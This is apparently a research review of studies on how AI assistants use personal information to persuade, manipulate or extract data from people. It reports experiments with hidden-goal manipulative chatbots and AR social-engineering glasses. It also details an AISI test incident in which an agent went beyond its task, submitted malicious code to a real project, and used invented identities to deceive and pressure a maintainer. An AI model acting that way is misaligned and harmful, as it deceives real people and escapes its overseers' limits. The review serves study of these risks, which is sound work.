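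*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT saves about its users. Eighty users requested their data under European privacy law and donated it, yielding 2,050 saved memories. A search for words such as "remember" and "save" found no explicit request from the user for 96% of them, though it may have missed requests phrased in other ways. GPT-4o classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 52% as containing psychological information, such as fears, wishes and plans. These shares are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

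According to Dash and colleagues, under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT was not supposed to save short-lived facts unless the user asked. Saved memories should therefore contain less situational context than the chats they came from. But ChatGPT can now also use past chats, and OpenAI describes a newer version of memory that continually updates a broader summary of the user.

Users can't easily tell which facts have influenced an answer. ChatGPT may list personal sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it.

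### Arguing against the experts

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether they would approve a fictional city's budget for a flood barrier. The budget set aside money for the project's risks, as experts had recommended, leaving less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked with an assistant, running on GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

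The assistant had the same prepared arguments for everyone, but the researchers varied two features of its answers, contextualization and warmth. To contextualize an answer, the assistant said it would explain the matter based on the person's background, then used analogies and terms from their field. Warm answers included greetings, praise and emojis. About 100 people received each of the four combinations.

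The assistant received only trait data about each person, namely their field of work or study and their hobbies. It received nothing about what was happening in anyone's life at the time.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approved at first, then rejected | Trust in its honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) | 5.09 |
| Neutral, with background | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) | 4.80 |
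| Warm, no background | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) | 4.87 |
| Warm, with background | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) | 4.79 |

Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how much confidence fell. Using the person's background made a neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive (95% interval 1.0 to 14.2). It seemed to make a warm assistant 4.1 points more persuasive, but this could be due to chance (−2.5 to 10.7). Warmth without the background also reduced persuasion, by 7.7 points. The neutral assistant that didn't use the background was the most persuasive on average, although its lead over the warm assistant that did use it could also be due to chance.

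One possible reason is that the background references made answers about 21 words longer with analogies that added no evidence about the flood budget. This would fit the finding from political conversations that facts persuade better than attention to the listener. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the warm answers grew just as much without becoming less persuasive. The researchers suggest that personal references may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one. They had also told participants in the contextualized groups that the assistant would use their details, which may have put some of them on guard.

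Neither feature detectably changed trust. Participants answered separate questions about whether they felt comfortable relying on the assistant and whether they considered it honest and unbiased. Those who thought it more honest moved further from the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. But they answered these questions after deciding, so some may have trusted the assistant because they had already agreed with it.

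Reliance, measured by whether people followed the assistant in their decision, was high in every group. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to an AI over experts, but the assistant spoke last and the experts never replied, so a human critic in the same position might have changed as many decisions.

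### Why confidence moved and decisions did not

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for why contextualization and warmth affected participants' confidence but had no detectable effect on their decisions. Every group received the same arguments, presented differently. Participants had nothing to lose by deciding badly, so they may have felt little of the uncertainty that makes people rely on a friendly adviser. Decisions also seemed to depend more on the person. Participants who said they knew more about AI were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation, and agreeable people were less likely to.

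A small loss of confidence may also not change a yes-or-no answer. Someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 80 to 70 may still approve the budget. Another person may trust the experts fully but reject the budget, believing the money would do more good in schools.

The study could also have missed a real effect of contextualization on decisions. If adding the person's background to the neutral assistant had affected decisions as strongly as it affected confidence, relative to how much people differ on each, the share who switched would have fallen by about 12 percentage points. With around 70 initial approvers in each group, a simple comparison would detect a difference that large only about a third of the time. The observed difference was 6 points in the expected direction, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 22.

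Another experiment did find an effect on decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three real but anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned. For half the participants, it tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographics and values but kept the evidence the same.

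With this personalization, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. It about doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). People felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and correctness were not detectably higher. Adapting the AI's style to their personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

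The assistant again had data about the user's traits, but this time the data was more relevant to the decision. Someone who values security has a reason to care about a stock's risks, whereas an analogy from gardening gives nobody a reason to cut a flood budget. The choice was also easier to change because the researchers had picked three comparably good stocks.

Pointing out risks to a cautious investor can be rational persuasion. But this AI already had its recommendation before it received any information about the person, then used the person's values to promote it. It could have used the same values to argue for a different ranking.

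### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied repeated use. (Akbulut also led the DeepMind paper on harmful manipulation cited at the start.) They analysed 992 people who talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants:

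- The control assistant kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory-based assistant received a summary of what the person had said in earlier sessions.
- The survey-based assistant received a description of the person drawn from a long questionnaire completed before the study.

The memory-based assistant had some situational context, some of it recent, but all of it came from what the person had told it. If someone described an exhausting friendship on the third day, the assistant could use this on the fifth, when the task was to plan a difficult conversation.

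The survey mostly supplied trait data, including personality, politics, values and hobbies. It also covered events in the past year, such as a new job, a separation or a serious illness. These events are situational context, but the questions were yes-or-no, so the assistant couldn't tell whether a separation had happened last week or eleven months ago.

The table compares each personalized assistant with the control. Asterisks mark differences that would be unlikely to arise by chance if each were the only one tested.

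| Outcome | Memory-based | Survey-based |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI (1 to 7), average | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| "I would act on the advice" (1 to 7), first day | −0.34* | −0.39* |
| Plausible AI suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.48* | +0.28 |
| Impossible AI suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Regret about sharing information or taking part | +0.08 | +0.14 |

Most changes came from repeated use. In every group, people felt closer to the AI over the five days and rated it more competent and useful. People clearly noticed the personalization, but it had no detectable effect on any of these trends.

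Participants with a personalized assistant were at first less willing to act on its advice than those with the control. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't explain the result for the memory-based assistant, which had no earlier conversations to use on the first day. They acknowledge that the cause may be that both personalized assistants had different instructions from the control. They estimate that by the fifth day the gap had shrunk from 0.39 to about 0.2 points for the survey-based assistant and was still about 0.26 for the memory-based one.

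On the last day, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI. Ten suggestions were possible, such as resetting a router, and ten were not, such as slicing bread. On average, people who had used the memory-based assistant accepted about 0.5 more possible suggestions than the control group, but not detectably more impossible ones. This is weak evidence that memory makes people more receptive to an AI's suggestions, because the result on possible suggestions was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes they tested.

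Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures in their messages rose in all groups, but fastest with the memory-based assistant. People using it averaged 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 in the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). They did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than the control group did. If the effect is real, an assistant that remembers its user will gradually learn more about them, even if it isn't instructed to draw out personal facts, as some chatbots are.

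None of the assistants was trying to change anyone's mind, so the study measured openness to advice rather than persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues also note that email archives, browsing histories and calendars might have different effects from the information the study used.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization in an assistant that was trying to manipulate people. The assistant ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and its hidden goal was to get people to hire the weaker of two candidates, give a coding assistant access to all their personal files, back a risky business plan or choose an investment with high fees. The study mainly examined a second AI that warned half the participants about manipulation.

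Each of the 120 participants had two conversations with the manipulative assistant, on different subjects. In one, the assistant received the person's scores on five personality traits and their answers to five questions about programming, chatbots and money, such as whether a single company's stock is usually safer than a fund. All of this was trait data, with nothing about the person's current circumstances. Some of it was relevant to the task, though, since a person who can't program may not realize what access to a home directory allows.

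| Decision | Change in the assistant's success rate with personal information |
|---|---|
| Access to files | −0.2 percentage points |
| Investment | +3.7 |
| Hiring | −18.8 |
| Business plan | +20.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and their simple average is only 1.2 points. But the study could reliably detect only a large effect. It had about 120 conversations with personal information and 120 without. With the assistant succeeding about half the time overall, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points. For a single decision, with about 30 conversations on each side, the difference would have to be about 36 points to have the same chance of being detected. These rough estimates treat all conversations as independent.

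By the same arithmetic, the 95% interval for the average runs from about −11 to +14 points. Automatic personalization improved the phishing emails in Braunschweig by 4.5 points, and personal information could have helped the assistant as much without the study detecting it. Reliably detecting a 5-point gain would take about 1,570 conversations in each group. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect of personalization.

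The researchers also ran 9,408 conversations in which language models played the people to be persuaded. Without the warning AI, the manipulative assistant succeeded in an estimated 29.7% of conversations when it had the target's profile and 27.7% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the larger number of conversations, this doesn't settle whether a profile helps an assistant manipulate humans, because any single model was a poor predictor of what people decided.

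## Systems that respond to a person's situation as it changes

In most of the studies so far, someone collected the information first and the system then used it. Assistants with stored memory picked up facts as they were used, but nobody had told them to seek those facts out. A system that gathers live context could ask Ines, the accounts clerk, why she is in a hurry, notice that she looks tired, or read her objection and answer it.

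Researchers have fairly good measurements of the effect of asking a person questions. The evidence on systems that watch a person's face and surroundings is much weaker, and the clearest case of an AI agent answering a suspicious person's objections is a single incident.

### Chatbots that draw out personal facts

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether a chatbot instructed to collect personal information can get people to reveal it. They randomly assigned 502 people to twelve chatbots, which combined four sets of instructions with three open models. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and they could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards.

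| Chatbot | What it did | Personal data collected | People caught giving false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal facts | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | About as much as the direct one | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Also sympathized, told stories about other people and promised confidentiality | Less, but far more than the benign one | 4 |

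A language model measured how much data each chatbot collected by counting the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories that included names, health conditions and credit card numbers. On a sample of 60 conversations, its labels agreed well with a researcher's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). All three malicious chatbots collected more personal information than the benign one, and chance can't plausibly explain the differences.

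The trial's best-known figure, that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information, comes from a King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), and does not appear in the paper. The press release does not identify the chatbots being compared, but the figure is presumably a ratio of two average counts. Such a ratio depends heavily on the baseline, and the counts for the benign chatbot were mostly close to zero. For example, if a malicious chatbot collects 5 facts per conversation, the ratio is 12.5 when the benign one collects 0.4, but 6.25 when it collects 0.8.

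The benign chatbot also rarely asked personal questions, which is one reason it collected so little. The ratio therefore mostly compares asking with not asking. Still, with the largest model, participants responded to 84% of the user-benefit chatbot's personal questions and 88% of the reciprocal one's.

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new people an optional form that promised a more personalized chat in return for their details. Only 12 (24%) filled in anything, while 93% and 97.5% of people disclosed something to the two chatbots used for comparison. But the form had a button for continuing without giving any data, which the chatbots lacked. The researchers also chose the two most successful chatbots for this comparison, so the gap would probably be smaller for the others.

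### More answers or truer ones

The count includes false answers, which some participants clearly gave. One introduced himself as "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)". The researchers took a sample of participants who admitted to giving false data and compared their answers to the chatbot with their records at the recruitment company. This confirmed false answers from 40 people, shown in the last column of the table. Only four of them had talked to a reciprocal chatbot, while 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit one. Part of that gap may arise because people told the reciprocal chatbots less, which left less to check. In the survey, though, people who had used the reciprocal chatbots were also less likely to report giving false data.

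The press release calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective, which is true only if truthful answers and low suspicion matter more than the amount of data collected. They may well matter more to a fraudster, since one wrong detail can expose a fraudulent message. People complained about the questions or showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots. They trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, although a few found the borrowed stories artificial. All three malicious types asked for personal data about equally often, so the difference seems to come from how they asked.

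The chatbots collected mostly trait data, most often age, hobbies and country. People tended to reveal situational context in the stories they told around these facts. One participant asked for honeymoon advice and, after a few friendly questions, explained that the wedding was in August, that the family was coming along and that her mother still opposed the marriage. These details count the same as an age and two hobbies in a tally of items, but they would give a fraudster several pretexts tied to a date.

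This was a randomized experiment with a large effect, so it is good evidence that a chatbot can obtain personal facts during a conversation. The larger of the two Llama models collected more, which suggests that today's models would do at least as well. However, the chatbots did not use the facts, so the trial does not show whether learning about the August wedding makes a chatbot more persuasive.

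### Secrets in a game

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. About 16,000 people played social deduction games, in which players try to work out what others are hiding. Participants had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. Gausen concluded that AI systems are "superhuman" at extracting secret information.

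The incentive improves on the King's College trial, where people lost nothing by answering. It also meant participants had to judge whether their partner was human, so the AI could gain by misleading them about what it was. With 16,000 participants, even a small advantage over human players would be clear.

But the talk includes no success rate for either the AI or the humans, so "superhuman" could mean a lead of two percentage points or forty. It also doesn't describe the secrets. If the game supplied them, a player who gave one away would lose only points, and people might guard their own bank details much better. The experiments give us reason to think that people's caution does not fully protect them, but without the numbers we can't estimate how much live questioning adds.

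Gausen also points out that an AI may use what it learns through its relationship with a user to persuade them more effectively. Testing this would require a two-stage experiment. The chatbot would first draw out facts about the user and then try to persuade them, while a control version would lose those facts before trying to persuade.

### Glasses that watch the other person

Face-to-face conversation reveals cues that text does not, such as a bored expression. Bi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering*, built a system that uses such cues. It runs on augmented-reality glasses with a camera, a microphone and a display that shows text to the wearer. A multimodal language model, which handles images as well as text, combines the target's facial expressions, speech and surroundings with a profile compiled from their public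 social media. An agent then suggests what the wearer could say, first to open the conversation, then to keep it going and finally to win the target's trust. It adjusts its suggestions after each reply.

In the paper's example, the target has recently graduated and likes a certain video game. The agent first brings up the graduation, then the game, and then claims to have attended the same university. It takes the facts for this from the target's profile and bases its timing partly on the live conversation.

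The study had 60 participants aged 23 to 62, who took turns playing the attacker and the target. Each took part in conversations in three settings, for 180 conversations in all. The attacker had no help in the first setting, the glasses and the language model in the second, and both of these plus the agent in the third. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire.

| Question about the other person, after using the full system | "Definitely" or "probably" |
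|---|---|
| Would you open a photo link they sent? | 93.3% |
| Would you add them on a social app? | 93.3% |
| Would you open a text message from them? | 91.7% |
| Would you answer their phone call? | 85.0% |

Bi and colleagues report these figures only for the full system. Without the same figures for unaided conversations, we can't tell whether the glasses had any effect. Most people would probably answer a call from someone they had just had a pleasant chat with. When asked whether they would have taken up the conversation without the glasses, 80% of participants gave one of the two most favourable answers, so this was a willing group to begin with. Participants had also played the attacker themselves and knew that their partner was another volunteer, so they had little reason to fear a link from that partner. Nobody sent any links, so the figures are stated intentions, like the clicks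 in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

The increase in trust is also hard to judge, because the paper's before and after figures cover different ratings. Before the conversation, 26.7% of participants gave the other person the top rating of 5, and afterwards 76.7% gave a 4 or a 5. Since 35% were sceptical or distrustful beforehand, up to 65% may already have chosen 4 or 5, so the real increase could be as small as 12 percentage points. Participants also gave the earlier rating from memory, because the questionnaire came after the conversation.

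The researchers compare all three settings on only one outcome, how good the experience was. With the full system, 76.7% called it very good, compared with 46.7% for the glasses and model without the agent. Both versions had a view of the target and access to the target's social data, so the higher rating came either from what the agent did with that information or from enthusiasm for a new gadget. A good rating also doesn't show that the conversation deceived anyone.

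The study shows that someone can build such a system with equipment on sale in 2025. It did not measure how much live context helps, which would have required giving some attackers the same glasses and profile without the information about the target's expressions and replies.

### A real maintainer and an invented reviewer

In July 2026, an AI agent in an AISI test put pressure on a real person who had not agreed to take part. AISI was testing how well models can break into computer networks by asking agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated one. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project (software whose code is public and that anyone can propose changes to). It then tried to get the change approved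 by the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

The agent had used public sources to research the maintainer's projects and which AI coding tools they used. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it also found an apparent connection between the maintainer's email address and the simulated network, and wrongly concluded that infecting the project would get it to its goal. It therefore chose its target because of a mistaken inference from personal information.

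A student at the University of Texas at Dallas then warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent replied under its invented identity that the code had been left in by accident after private testing, and kept insisting that the maintainer accept the change. A second invented person joined the discussion, claiming to be a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found it helpful.

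The student did not know that the two people were an AI agent, and later told Reuters that their replies had caused some doubt about the warning. But the student ran the code in an isolated environment, analysed it with help from another Claude model, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request. The whole effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent had also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, without success. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

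The invented review is a clear case of deception. It depended on live context, because an email written in advance could not have answered an objection the student had not yet made. But someone who knew only the discussion, and nothing about the maintainer's life, could have written all the reported replies. The incident is therefore better evidence about responding to people than about personalization.

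### What one attempt can show

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That percentage does not measure how often the model tries to manipulate people, because several of the 19 actions were not aimed at persuading anyone, most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the dispute with the student and the maintainer happened only once. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind.

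We can also infer very little from one failure about how often such an attempt would succeed, because a method that usually works and one that almost never works can both fail once. The student's moment of doubt suggests that the replies were somewhat persuasive, but it is one person's recollection. Another maintainer might have had no volunteer to check the code, and the attempt might then have succeeded.

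The conditions were also unusual, because in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. This may have pushed it towards more drastic methods. AISI adds that the error can't be the full explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs with the correct instructions. The incident shows that an agent can start pressuring a stranger without being told to, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use.

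### How the agent read the evidence about its target

The agent called the maintainer a "persona", as if the person were a character in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at how it arrived at this idea. Two of its reasons were that the maintainer's profile listed AI tools and that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Both were true, but many real developers use such tools, so neither was evidence that this one was fictional.

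To find out whether better information would have stopped the attack, the researchers recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its code. They edited the agent's summary of its own work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Another AI model simulated everything that followed, so no real person was involved.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that the attack was harmful and outside the task's limits. But when the researchers let it keep working, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval about 4% to 30%).

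Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. They also built 100 other simulated scenarios and found that models other than Mythos 5 made the same kind of attack in a range of them.

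These measured rates make it unlikely that the attack was a freak event. They also suggest that an agent can have accurate information about a person's situation and still fail to consider it when deciding whether to target them. But the rates measure only how often a model goes ahead with an attack. Because the maintainer was simulated, the experiments can't show how often a real one would give in.

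## How manipulation tests before release treat personal information

The Mythos 5 agent had researched the maintainer on the web before pressuring them. Tests of whether a new model can manipulate people mostly leave this step out. In Google DeepMind's studies, the largest with real participants, the model argued with strangers, and the published method includes no profile of them. Automated tests often give the simulated target, a language model playing the person to be persuaded, a detailed personal history that the model being tested cannot see. Google's rules call for a manipulation assessment before a new frontier model is released but do not mention personal data. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release.

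### Nine studies with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose definitions of persuasion and manipulation appear at the start, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in Britain, the United States and India. They ran three studies in each country, on public policy, finance and health. Participants considered, for example, whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or which of two invented supplements to take for better sleep.

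Participants gave a starting view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- With explicit steering, people talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- With non-explicit steering, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
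- In the control group, people turned over cards with written arguments and talked to no AI.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

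The cards also favoured one side, so the results measure how much more a chatbot persuades than a one-sided leaflet. The British political experiments instead compared AI with no persuasion. In the table, which uses the published counts, "changed sides" means someone who had leaned against the assigned position crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
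|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated from the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial from the bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed beliefs most in finance, where explicit steering multiplied the odds of changing sides by 3.44 (95% interval 2.63 to 4.51). Explicit steering multiplied those odds by 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health.

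Actions moved less than beliefs. Only two of the six measures of action, investing the bonus and signing the petition, rose by more than chance would easily explain. After the cards, 34% of people signed the petition, compared with 39% to 40% after talking to the AI. This difference may mostly reflect the change in beliefs. People saw only a petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted only if it also matched the side the AI or the cards had argued for. An AI that changed more minds would therefore collect more signatures even if it made nobody more willing to sign.

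In the health studies, non-explicit steering did worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned in the intended direction (50% versus 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model cautious about health. Participants found the model repetitive on health and less knowledgeable than on the other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

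### How often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues separately measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. They measured propensity by having another language model check every response in the policy studies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group.

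With explicit steering, where the model was told to manipulate, 30.3% of responses contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% without it. Explicit steering changed only slightly more minds on policy (49% against 46%, a gap that could be due to chance), but it clearly did better than non-explicit steering in the health studies. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

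People were less likely to move towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. They also did not correct these results for the number of comparisons.

The counts are uncertain because the judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts agreed with the judging model only slightly more often than chance, and with ordinary people no more often than chance.

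None of the eight tactics involves using facts about the person. Suppose an assistant waits until Ines, the accounts clerk, is running for her flight before recommending a fund with high fees. If it doesn't appeal to fear or guilt or invent a deadline, this measure of propensity would record no manipulation.

### What the model knew about the participants

The published method describes a goal and, for explicit steering, a set of tactics. It mentions no profile, web search or memory of earlier conversations. After their last decision, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and, in the finance and health studies, about their attitudes to financial risk or their own health. The model therefore could not have used those answers.

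The model could still learn about people as they talked. In the health studies, participants also chose to discuss sleep, digestion or inflammation, whichever concerned them most. Someone who had been sleeping badly might have picked sleep, which would have given the model a little situational context. But everyone who picked sleep read about the same two supplements.

Akbulut and colleagues leave personalization to later research, which they suggest could examine "highly personalised, subliminal techniques to exploit vulnerable populations". Their studies could have included a simpler test, in which the same model talked to a fourth group using a profile of each participant. If that group had been as large as the others, the nine studies combined would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points in the share of people who changed sides.

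In the paper's conclusion that "context matters," context means the subject and the country. Ines's context would therefore be finance in Britain, whether she was at her desk or at the conference.

The evidence that the AI's influence differs between countries is also weaker than it looks. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these comparisons combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had only read the cards. Indian participants were more willing to give up money in the health studies, for example, but they may have been more willing whether they talked to the AI or read the cards. To show a difference in the AI's influence, the researchers would have to compare its advantage over the cards across countries.

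### Tests in which a model plays the target

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and some topics are too dangerous to test on people. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) sorts persuasion tests into four kinds, which treat personal information differently.

| Kind of test | Who reacts to the message | Personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, with people | The person who supplied the information | Yes |
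| Unpersonalized, with people | People other than those who wrote the prompts | No |
| AI judge | A model that rates messages meant for people | Usually none |
| Fully simulated | A model playing the target | Simulated at best |

Kowal and colleagues consider the first kind the most realistic but often too costly or unethical, and cite the unauthorized Reddit experiment as a warning. They place OpenAI's r/changemyview test and a persuasion study by Anthropic in the second kind.

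The paper's own test is fully simulated. It has 600 statements, from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and a target who starts out disagreeing. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the target should join the terrorist group ISIS. The test counts only attempts to persuade, whether or not they work, so the target doesn't have to be a good model of how people change their minds.

The target still has to behave realistically enough for the model to respond as it normally would. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of responses containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. They suspect that simulated participants behave differently from real ones. Part of the gap may also exist because the researchers could give the model stronger instructions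 when no real person was taking part.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated users both psychological vulnerabilities and a specific situation that led them to ask for advice, which is closer to situational context than a list of traits. It compared 13 models in 1,000 scenarios and found that users kept less of their independence when the AI manipulated more (a correlation of −0.89 between averages). However, OpenAI's GPT-4o was both the judge and every simulated user, so the result may partly reflect GPT-4o's ideas about how manipulated people behave. The study compared models, scenarios and instructions, but did not test whether an assistant manipulates more successfully when it knows more about the user.

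### A profile that the persuader cannot see

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models persuade simulated clients with individual profiles. Its nearly 700 cases cover debates, requests for psychological help and everyday favours such as a lift to the airport. The profiles are mostly trait data, such as personality and way of speaking. For the debates, a model wrote the profiles from statistics about real Reddit users, including the topics they browsed and the kinds of words they used.

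DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the client and receives the profile, but the persuader must infer what the client is like over three rounds of conversation. DeepSeek-v3.2 then rates each conversation on three nine-point scales: general quality, how well the persuader adapted to the client, and how far the client's position moved.

Scores for adapting to the client correlate with scores for persuasion at 0.77, but scores for general quality do so almost as strongly, at 0.75. The first correlation therefore doesn't show that personalization is the main reason a conversation persuades. The same judge gave all three scores, so a conversation it rated highly overall could have scored well on everything.

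In a more informative experiment, Han and colleagues let the persuaders in the debates read the client's profile and told them to plan their approach. Persuasion scores rose by 18% on average, or a little under one point on the nine-point scale, and all ten models improved. Inaccurate profiles had little effect, which suggests that most of the gain came from correct information rather than from planning.

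Even so, an 18% gain with simulated clients may be weak evidence about people, because the model playing the client follows the profile as a script. If the profile describes the client as caring about results, the model will try to respond to arguments about results, and a persuader with the profile can predict this. A person's profile describes them only partially, and they may not behave in line with it.

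Han and colleagues also improved persuasion by training a model to infer the client's profile from the conversation and pass it to the persuader. The inferred profile is a simple form of live context, although it describes the client's traits rather than events in the client's day.

### Checking simulated clients against people

The researchers checked the simulated clients in two ways, both using debates. First, they took real Reddit debates and replaced the user's last reply with one written by the simulated client. They then tested whether the judge's scores could separate debates in which the real user had changed their mind from those in which they hadn't, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge reached 0.96 with the real last reply and 0.67 with the simulated one, or 0.61 if the client had no profile. The judge was therefore good at recognizing a changed mind,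 but the simulated client was not much better than chance at predicting one.

For the second check, five people described themselves and then debated with a persuader model. Simulated clients based on their descriptions had the same debates. Across the 50 conversations, the average persuasion scores were close, at 4.94 for people and 4.77 for simulated clients, but the correlation between paired scores was only 0.45. Simulated clients might therefore be used to estimate a model's average performance fairly well, but not to predict reliably which conversations will succeed.

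Both sets of scores came from the judging model, so the comparison does not include whether the participants themselves thought they had changed their minds. Five people are also too few to represent users in general.

### Targets with a personal history

Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue in *A Thousand Faces* that a list of beliefs and wishes is not enough to make a target realistic. In their example, two people both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first person, but the second needs someone else to do the work.

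One test uses 1,000 invented people, five for each of 200 disputed factual claims. Each person has a background that explains why they hold their view, whom they trust and what might change their mind. The persuader sees only the public facts of the case, its own goal and the conversation.

To find out what the histories add, Zhuang and colleagues ran conversations with 100 of these people in two versions:

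| What the simulated target received | Personal reasons used to weigh arguments | Personal statements that matched the supplied material |
|---|---|---|
| Basic identity and initial view | 2.1 | 63% |
| Full background | 4.1 | 85% |

Targets given a full background drew on about twice as many personal reasons and made up less about themselves. The comparison did not measure whether they became easier or harder to persuade.

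Persuasion succeeded less often in this test than in three others. With DeepSeek playing the targets, the best method succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 89% to 100% in the others. The histories may have contributed to the lower rate, but this test also defined success more strictly. The target had to accept the corrected facts without conditions and intend to correct their earlier claim in future. A target who only agreed to mention the other side's denial counted as unpersuaded.

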